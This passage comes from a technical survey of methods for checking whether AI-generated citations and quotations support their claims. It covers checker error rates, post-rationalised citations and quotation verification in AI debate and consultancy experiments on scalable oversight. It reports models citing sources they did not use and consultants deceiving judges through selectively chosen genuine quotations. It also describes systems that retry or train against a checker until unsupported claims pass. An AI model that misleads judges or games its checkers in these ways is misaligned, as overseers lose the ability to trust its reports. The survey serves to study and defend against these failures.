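| The drug relieved pain in every patient | "the drug relieved pain in every patient" | Fully supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |

Testing the quotation alone shows whether a reader can verify the claim on the spot. Testing the document shows whether the claim fits the source. Both are worth knowing, and a developer who runs both tests can respond to each combination differently:

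| Quotation alone | Whole document | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | Supports the claim | Show the claim and the quotation |
| Doesn't support it | Supports the claim | Look for a better or longer quotation |
| Supports the claim | Doesn't support it | Treat the quotation as misleading |
| Doesn't support it | Doesn't support it | Remove or rewrite the claim |

The second row is common. It describes nearly half of Claude Opus 5's claims in the clinical-guideline test.

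A checker that reads the whole cited document can approve a citation that gives the wrong page. *InsightRAG*'s judge reads the complete cited paper, with page numbers marked, and has to name the page of the strongest passage. For legal citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* allows the checker to read either the whole document or just the cited pages, and only the second option tests the page number.

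The checker has to compare the answer with the original source. Some systems shorten retrieved passages with a summarising model before the answering model reads them. If the checker uses those summaries, it credits the answer for agreeing with text that another model wrote. Mody calls this "attribution laundering". With one summariser, citation precision was 0.86 measured against the summaries and 0.12 measured against the original sentences.

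The true gap is probably smaller. To trace a summary back to its source, Mody's software looked for single sentences that entail it. A summary such as "The drug reduced pain in mice but not in patients over 60" would fail if its evidence were split between two sentences. The same entailment model did the tracing and the scoring, so its mistakes could add up. When the shortening step instead selected whole sentences and kept their labels, precision was 0.49 by either measure, so there was no gap.

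### CiteEval: is entailment the right question?

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that entailment is a poor measure of citation quality, for three main reasons.

First, an entailment test does not compare the cited source with others the answer could have cited. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets a full score, even if a physics textbook was among the search results. A citation that supports half of a statement scores zero, even if no better source was available.

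Second, some sentences need no citation, such as those that repeat the user's question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences in the answer or state that nothing was found. ALCE gives these sentences a recall of 0 if they have no citation.

Third, a yes or no can't distinguish a redundant citation from a misleading one.

Their alternative has three steps. The checker sees the question, all the retrieved passages and the whole answer, and then

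1. decides where each statement comes from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, the rest of the answer or the model's own knowledge;
2. for statements from the passages, lists the edits that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one;
3. rates the citations from 1 to 5.

The last step produces two ratings. GPT-4o gives one after it has listed the edits. A formula predicts the other from the edits, using weights fitted to human ratings. In the formula, a missing citation lowers the rating more than a superfluous one does. The final score combines the two ratings.

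To test the method, Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,000 answers. The table shows how closely each method's scores followed the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Method | Model | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE's citation recall | Trained entailment model | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Each citation judged separately, full support only | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.22 |
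| Recall with a label for partial support | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Judging by the second row, switching to a general model helps little if the scoring rule stays crude. Allowing for partial support helped more.

However, the comparison favours CiteEval because the people followed its guidelines, making the same kinds of edits and considering credibility and redundancy. A method that measures only support was bound to agree with them less. The results show that GPT-4o can apply these guidelines fairly well, but not that the guidelines suit every purpose.

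One of CiteEval's guidelines is risky for checking quotations. It exempts statements that come from the model's own knowledge, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could support them. A product that promises a quotation for every factual claim has to catch those statements. Entailment is still the right test for whether a quotation proves a claim, and CiteEval's edits are more useful for choosing between several quotations that prove it.

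Exempting statements from scoring can also change which system looks best. Xu and colleagues calculated one score that penalises missing citations and another that skips uncited statements. LongCite-9B, a model trained to cite, left about 44% of its statements uncited. It scored 0.56 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second.

### Support and causal faithfulness

A quotation can fully support a claim that the model didn't get from it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if

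- the document was among those the model retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal influence on the statement.

A support checker tests only the second condition. Systems that write first and search for sources afterwards fail the third condition by design. These systems make up 18% of the approaches based on external sources in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues.

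Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

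The last figure is hard to interpret, because an answer may cite such a passage again even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted the rate at which it cited each passage without the added words. When the altered passage was relevant but previously uncited, the model moved its citation there for between 2.9% and 14.8% of claims, depending on the question set. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film, but cited the plot summary of a cartoon after the researchers added four words of its answer to that summary. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search and answer correctly were no better.

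This experiment shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. The answers didn't necessarily come from memory, since the model could have read about Ledger in the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They classified a claim as coming from the passages if it gave the changed fact, and from memory if it gave the original. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

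The result depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects an obviously wrong date in a passage may still have used the passage. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported both dates and objected to the source. The small changes are therefore probably the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

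Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models were no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory. They conclude that checking for support can't detect these claims, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. But in this test, the cited sources disagreed with the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed date for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so this result mainly shows that the entailment models failed to detect wrong dates.

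*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness can only be assessed by looking inside the model, and alters the model's internal activity to find the parts that influence citations. This conclusion holds when the source and the model's memory agree, since the answer and quotation can then be identical whether the model used the source or its memory.

Whether a model took a claim from the source or from memory matters little to a reader who only wants to know if the claim is true, as long as the quotation entails it and the source is right. It matters more when documents change. If a new edition of a guideline halves a dose, a model that relies on memory may keep giving the old dose. A developer can test for this by slightly changing numbers in copies of the system's own documents, asking the same questions, and counting the answers that cite the altered passage but keep the old number.

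## Measuring the errors of support checkers

A support checker can go wrong in two ways. It can pass an unsupported claim, which is a **miss**, or flag a supported one, which is a **false alarm**. A miss leaves a bad claim in front of the reader, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time or removes a good claim. A developer needs to know both rates:

- miss rate = misses / all unsupported claims
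- false-alarm rate = false alarms / all supported claims

Many papers count "supported" as the positive result, so their "false positives" are misses in these terms.

### Validating a checker on one's own material

1. Draw a random sample of claims and their quotations from the system's real answers. Include claims that the checker passes, because labelling only the flagged ones can't reveal any misses.
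2. Write a labelling guide that says whether partial support counts, and try it out on a small batch.
3. Have at least two people label every pair separately. Give them the same text as the checker, and hide its verdict.
4. Mix in some pairs with known answers to test the labellers.
5. Measure how often the labellers agree, discuss the disagreements, and mark any pair that remains disputed as ambiguous.
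6. Decide which error rates would be acceptable, then run the checker and calculate both.

The labellers have to answer the same question as the checker. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that asking experts which of several reports they prefer is a poor way to validate a specific measure such as citation support. The experts agreed on only 55% of such comparisons.

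Even good labellers make mistakes. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Checking claims against the wider literature, as they had to, is much harder than comparing them with a quotation, but the result still shows why step 4 is worth doing.

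Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people label 100 claims and each marks 10 as unsupported, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 claims, although they share only half of their flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is only 0.44. For CiteEval, Xu and colleagues ran three pilot rounds to clear up their guidelines and then collected three independent sets of ratings. They reached 0.774 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

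Measuring how many unsupported claims a checker catches takes a larger sample than it may seem. If a checker catches 80 of 100 unsupported claims, its 80% catch rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If only a tenth of the system's claims are unsupported, finding 100 of them takes about 1,000 labelled claims. Planting errors reduces this number, as it does when testing displays, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

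Fixing the pass mark in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) set a pass mark of 0.65 AUC for two scores that were meant to separate passages that contradict a claim from passages that don't address it. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random pair of examples, one from each group, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Both scores got 0.008, so they ranked the examples almost exactly backwards.

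### How well checkers do

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined examples from seven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of around 80%, but only 61% on questions written by experts. Stricter prompts mostly replaced misses with false alarms.

Some of a checker's apparent errors are errors in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 checkers on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found that 6.7% of the examples had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous, as when the document has "1000.3" and the claim has "1000". After the researchers corrected or removed these examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, the best result without examples in the prompt. Part of this rise came from how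 they chose which labels to re-examine, since they checked only those that differed from the answer of at least one of four other models. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt takes little effort and improved 11 of the 12 general models.

Results from 2026 vary with the material:

- *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared a checker with an expert on citations in Chinese legal reports and found a kappa of 0.82. This average includes whether the cited law or case exists, which is probably easier to judge than support.
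- Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements without knowing which model or unit size had produced them. Their checker's citation F1 matched theirs exactly for 81% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.71.
- Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, tested checkers on claims about video, audio and figures. The best F1 on 917 human-labelled examples was 73.1%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

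A single score can hide large differences between checkers. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on a report with 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the claims. The F1 for supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. But two checkers with almost the same F1 made very different mistakes:

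| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for supported claims | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate | 18% | 47% |
| Miss rate (calculated from the paper's other figures) | 14% | 2% |

A model's price did not predict its accuracy, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. The test used only one report, and newer models have since come out, so developers should repeat the comparison rather than rely on its ranking.

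Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found an even wider range among older checkers. They tested five on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
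| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

Most of this variation seems to come from how strict the checkers are. The three that give a continuous score had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.90, so they were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

The same five checkers then judged AI-written answers about scientific papers. They flagged between about 3% and 18% of the citations as unsupported, depending on the checker. These figures show that error rates don't carry over from one kind of material to another. In the earlier test, DeBERTa-NLI flagged 75% of supported claims and 97% of unsupported ones. At those rates it would have flagged at least 75% of these citations, but it flagged at most about 18%.

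### Which errors dominate

Checkers tend to fail on details. Li and colleagues examined 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5 and attributed 66% of them to fine-grained information, for example when the model overlooked a number, name or qualification, or failed to make an inference or made a wrong one. In one case, the model accepted the claim that a party leader was a traitor, although the source described him as having fallen out of favour with the regime. Another 26.8% arose because the labellers had seen more of the source than the model had.

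The invented document can illustrate three typical errors:

| Claim | Quotation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The drug did not reduce pain in the human trial | S3 | Miss: the checker overlooks that S3 covers only patients over 60 |
| The drug did not reduce pain in patients over 50 | S3 | Miss: the checker overlooks the changed number |
| The drug worked in mice but not in trial patients over 60 | S2 and S3 | False alarm: the checker doesn't combine the two sentences |

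People can also make mistakes when checking a claim requires inference. One claim in *AttributionBench* was that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the quoted evidence, by 2026 Ireland would not have played in the finals since a match "24 years earlier". The researchers concluded that this evidence could not establish the claim, although subtracting 24 from 2026 gives 2002.

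Current general models catch most deliberately introduced errors. In the test by Leung and colleagues, the eight checkers rejected nearly all claims that reversed the source's meaning, and about 86% of claims with the subtlest changes, such as understating an effect or mixing true and false details. The checkers' main weakness was rejecting good citations. Small specialised checkers still have trouble with inference. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker, did much worse than the best general model on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

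### Research agents: working links, unsupported claims

A research agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. Software checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Four of the results were:

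| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily conclude that the report is well supported.

As the limit on tool calls (such as searches) rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%.

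The scoring rules may explain part of this fall. The checker compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so a claim that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Both rules penalize long reports that draw on many sources. The relevance check read no more than 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support check had a similar limit, it would have failed claims whose evidence came later on the page. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting passages short can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported citations.

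### What a flag is worth

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 20% of the supported ones. It therefore flags 80 unsupported claims and 180 supported ones. Only 31% of the 260 flagged claims are unsupported, and the checker misses 20 unsupported claims.

This checker would have a macro-F1 of 80% on a balanced test set, about the same as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in *AttributionBench*. Most of its flags are wrong here because good claims outnumber bad ones nine to one. In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

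*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the checker would flag 206 claims, and about 4% of those would be unsupported. So when a system makes fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of its checker's flags are wrong, even though the checker hasn't changed.

The error rates that Leung and colleagues measured would give these results for 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported:

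| | Example above | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 80 | 86 | 98 |
| Good claims flagged | 180 | 165 | 423 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 34% | 19% |
| Bad claims that pass | 20 | 14 | 2 |

GPT-OSS-120B lets very little through, but a reviewer would have to read more than half of all the claims.

The same arithmetic can correct a published rate. If a checker flags a share *q* of all claims, the true share of unsupported claims is

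*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

In the example, (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) gives the correct 10%. Onweller and colleagues found that 52.3% of GPT-5.4's claims were unsupported when it worked as a research agent. The true figure would be about 50% if their checker had GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, but about 10% if it had GPT-OSS-120B's. Their checker may not have either set of error rates, but the gap shows that an unsupported rate means little without the checker's error rates.

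### Setting the threshold

If a checker gives each claim a score, the developer can choose how many misses to tolerate. Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction:

1. Collect *n* claims that people have labelled as unsupported.
2. Run the checker on them and sort their scores from lowest to highest, where a high score means the claim is probably supported.
3. To catch a share *t* of unsupported claims, calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × *t* and round up.
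4. Flag every new claim whose score is no higher than the *k*th score on the list.

With 99 labelled claims and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported claim's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it doesn't limit the number of false alarms.

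The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported claims are like the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues made unsupported examples by pairing claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper, then set a threshold to catch 90% of them. That threshold caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in a harder set that people had labelled. The labelled examples should therefore be mistakes the system really made, rather than claims paired with random quotations.

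### Trying until something passes

A miss rate describes one attempt, but many systems make several. They may write 16 answers and keep the one that scores best, or try again whenever the checker objects. If a checker misses 20% of unsupported claims and a system tries 16 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%.

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
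|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 16 attempts, the checker would have to miss no more than about 0.3% of unsupported claims.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts may not be, so the chance that at least one passes could be higher or lower. Sixteen rewordings of one claim will tend to pass or fail together, and if they always did, the chance would stay at 20%. But a system that learns from each rejection could succeed more often than independent guesses would. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because keeping whatever passes favours claims that the checker wrongly accepts.

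Training a model on the checker's verdicts also selects for claims that pass the checker, across many thousands of answers. Leung and colleagues point out that when the checker misses an unsupported claim, the model is rewarded for a bad citation, and that false alarms may teach it to hedge or cite less. A developer who trains against one checker should evaluate the results with another and have people label a fresh sample of claims that passed. The old threshold guarantee no longer applies, because training has changed which unsupported claims reach the checker.

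### When to block, flag or ask a person

Blocking a whole answer because of one flag is rarely sensible. If an answer contains ten supported claims and the false-alarm rate is 20%, the checker will flag at least one of them 89% of the time, again assuming independence. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would block about 10% of such answers. A checker may block automatically if the developer has measured a very low false-alarm rate on the system's own material, or if a block does little harm, such as when it only removes a single claim or sends the model back for a better quotation. The number of retries should be small and fixed, because with a 20% miss rate, an unsupported claim has a 36% chance of passing in two attempts.

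In most other cases, the checker should only flag the claim. Goo and colleagues mark a doubtful citation as unverified and leave the sentence in place for a person to review. The label should read something like "Compare this claim with the quotation" rather than call the claim false or unsupported, since most flags may be wrong.

When a single miss could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose or a legal deadline, a person must decide whether each claim is supported, including the claims that the checker passed. In the example with 1,000 claims, reviewing only the 260 flagged claims would leave 20 bad claims among the 740 that passed. Where the stakes are lower, regularly checking a random sample of passed claims will show whether the miss rate is rising.

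People should also settle cases where checkers disagree or the wording is ambiguous. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues did much better at this than at checking claims from scratch. When they reviewed disputes between the current label and an AI checker's verdict, with reasons for both, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over four rounds. The AI checkers also improved between rounds, which may explain part of the gain. Reviewers may accept a checker's mistakes once they see its reasoning, as raters did in the fact-checking study described at the start.

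## Quote verification in AI debate and consultancy

In all the methods so far, one system chooses the quotations, and a reader who sees only those can't tell what it left out. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers, so each has a reason to look for and quote missing passages that hurt the other's case. A consultancy has only one adviser, so the judge has to uncover omissions by asking questions.

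Researchers test these protocols because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem known as scalable oversight. To recreate that gap in several experiments, researchers let the advisers read a story but hid it from the judge, so quotations were the judge's only direct evidence.

Suppose the hidden text is the invented document, and the question is whether the drug reduced pain in older patients. One adviser quotes "In the human trial it did reduce pain in patients over 60", and the other quotes the same sentence with "not" after "did". The judge can't tell which quotation is genuine, but a string search of the document will find only the genuine one. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, an adviser with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right.

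### Human debaters with certified quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both advisers and judges. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The texts used in the study were science fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

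A debate had four steps:

1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, updated the probabilities, and either ended the debate or continued it.
4. The debaters replied in turn, and the debate went back to step 3.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be certified quotations from the story. A consultant's limits were twice as high, so that a round of consultancy could contain as much text as a round of debate. The interface highlighted certified quotations in yellow to show the judge that they were verbatim. A panel beside the transcript listed them in the order they appeared in the story. With the invented document, this panel would show that "the company withdrew that statement" comes after "the drug relieved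 pain in every patient", whichever a debater quoted first.

The limit on quotations prevents the judge from reading the whole story through the debate. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story per round, and revealing all of it would take about 55 rounds. Judges also lost points for every extra round. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate, the score was

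log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Another round that raises *p* from 80% to 85% adds 0.09 to the first term, which exceeds the round's 0.05 penalty. A round that raises *p* from 90% to 92% adds only 0.03.

The researchers ran the same protocols with GPT-4 as the adviser. The judges were always people.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
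| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotations | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |

With human advisers, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy partway through the study, and the mix of debaters changed over time.

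Judges did better in debates than in human consultancies even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so the amount of quoted text can't explain debate's advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and couldn't, so debaters need less direct evidence. Consultants have no opponent, and those who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

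With GPT-4 as the adviser, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human advisers and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the correct one.

A fixed limit on quotations may not always be necessary. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 to win debates about QuALITY passages. The debater could quote without limit, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. The researchers would have added a penalty or a limit if it had risen sharply. Developers who train debaters should monitor how much they quote, because a debate no longer tests whether a judge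 can decide from selected evidence if the debater quotes most of the passage.

### Verified and unverified labels

Khan and colleagues used language models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, as advisers and tested both people and models as judges. Software labelled each tagged quotation as verified or unverified using a string search that ignored capitalisation and punctuation, so "15 mg" would match "1.5 mg". Both the judge and the other debater saw the labels, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

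Debaters were told to point out when their opponent's argument lacked direct quotations. This gives the judge some protection against invented words that an adviser doesn't tag as quotations.

The software's way of shortening arguments could produce misleading quotations. Debaters had a limit of 150 words per argument and consultants 300. If the system couldn't get enough arguments of the right length, it truncated the ones that were too long. If the cut fell inside a quotation, the software added a closing tag so that it could still check the remaining text. A quoted sentence could therefore lose an important qualification at the end and still get the "verified" label, although the system did mark the argument as truncated.

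The main results, all with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser, were:

| What the judge sees | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | At least 89% (estimated) | 92.5% |

The human test used 47 questions, 21 judges and 953 judgements. Human judges in debates did nearly as well as people who had read the story. They were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Their confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, at least in debates where they could not question the debaters. In those debates, keeping only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those judgements were correct.

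The system also generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. In debates, where selection also improves the opponent's reply, this made judges more accurate. In consultancies it made them less accurate, because it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. The string search can't prevent this, since a persuasive case for a wrong answer can consist entirely of genuine quotations.

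Stronger debaters tended to use more and longer verified quotations, and weaker debaters made up a larger share of their quotations. A high share of verified quotations is therefore partly a sign of a capable model, which may also be better at choosing misleading evidence.

### Quotations alone, arguments alone, or both

Khan and colleagues also tested advisers who could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both adviser and judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Advisers with the wrong answer could lie more easily when they didn't have to quote, and any free text helped them make their case. The researchers still allowed both quotations and arguments in the main experiments, because that is more natural for human readers.

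People seem to rely on the quotations too. In a survey after one round of trials, 81% of the 16 judges who responded said they mostly based their decisions on quotations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) takes this test as a sign that verified quotations contribute more to the judge's accuracy than the arguments do. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because no version let advisers use quotations without labels. It shows only that a judge does better with checked quotations than with none. The amount of source text may also matter. If the same word limit applied to all three versions, an adviser that wrote only quotations could have shown the judge more of the story.

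Labels work only if the judge pays attention to them, and model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite explicit instructions not to. A developer can instead replace failed quotations in the transcript with a notice, such as "This adviser gave a quotation that does not occur in the source." The judge can then take the failure into account when assessing the adviser. Some quotations fail only because of a small copying error, so the adviser should get one chance to correct the quotation before the judge sees anything.

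### Why judges still chose wrong answers

Both teams read the transcripts of the debates and consultancies that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. A single mistake could have several causes, and the two teams used somewhat different categories. This table combines the ones most relevant to quotations:

| Cause of the wrong judgement | Michael et al., consultancies | Michael et al., debates | Khan et al., consultancies | Khan et al., debates |
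|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Adviser with the correct answer chose or used evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked evidence or a clear argument | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Debater with the correct answer didn't respond properly to the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly prove the correct answer | – | – | 5% | 26% |

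(A dash means that the category did not apply or that the team did not use it.)

These percentages are shares of the wrong judgements only. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Hidden evidence therefore contributed to a wrong judgement in about 16% of all consultancies, and poor use of evidence by the correct side contributed to one in about 8% of all debates. Michael and colleagues' figures are based on only about 25 mistakes per protocol, so their 52% is about 13 consultancies.

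In a typical failed consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer, quoted passages that seemed to support it, and avoided those that would have disproved it. With the invented document, a consultant could argue that the drug relieves pain and quote "The drug reduced pain in mice." If the judge asked about people, the consultant could quote the press release. Both quotations would pass the string search. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether there isn't any or the consultant is hiding it.

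In a debate, the opponent could answer with the sentence about the human trial. The judge then depends on the opponent to find it, which explains why poor use of evidence was the most common cause of mistakes in debates. Debaters often failed to use a quotation from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or refuted their opponent. Other debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of adding new ones.

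Today's models are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, so they may make this mistake less often. But a model that copies text accurately can still choose poor quotations, as Claude Opus 5's results in the clinical-guideline test showed.

Choosing better quotations won't help when the text only implies the answer or when the evidence is scattered across many passages. Debate may make this problem worse, because a judge who has learned to rely on quotations may side with the debater whose case is easier to support with quotations.

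Debate can also look better than it is if debaters concede. Models trained to be honest often do this when they have to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's task trivial. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and adjusting their prompts. Anyone who repeats the experiment should count the concessions and report accuracy on the remaining debates.

### Which later experiments check quotations

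The word "debate" in a paper's title doesn't mean that anyone checked the quotations, or that there were any.

| Experiment | What the judge can't see | Check on quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story | Interface marks certified quotations |
| Khan and colleagues | A story | String search, with labels |
| Kenton and colleagues, three tasks with articles | An article | String search, with labels |
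| Kenton and colleagues, six other tasks | Nothing | No source to quote |
| COVID-19 debates (2025) | A pool of web sources | Advisers tag their own evidence |
| Code and logic debates (2026) | Nothing | No source to quote |

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the advisers had an article that the judge could not see. Software checked every passage the advisers extracted and labelled it verified or unverified. The researchers asked for "passages" instead of "quotes" because models asked for quotes tended to look for dialogue and often found nothing in articles without characters. Asking for "quotes" is an easy mistake to make in any prompt that requests quotations.

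On these three tasks, debate made most model judges more accurate than consultancy or no help did. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than without one. All of the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

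Quotation checks would not have prevented most of the errors on those other tasks. The judge made a logical error in 11 of the 12 failed logic-puzzle debates that the researchers examined. In one of 12 failed debates about common misconceptions, however, the judge would have needed verified information from outside the debate to decide.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and used TruthfulQA, one of the tasks that had no article to quote. Its results therefore provide little evidence about quotation checks.

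*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studies debate in a setting closer to how people might use it in practice. GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19 and cited web sources. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancies.

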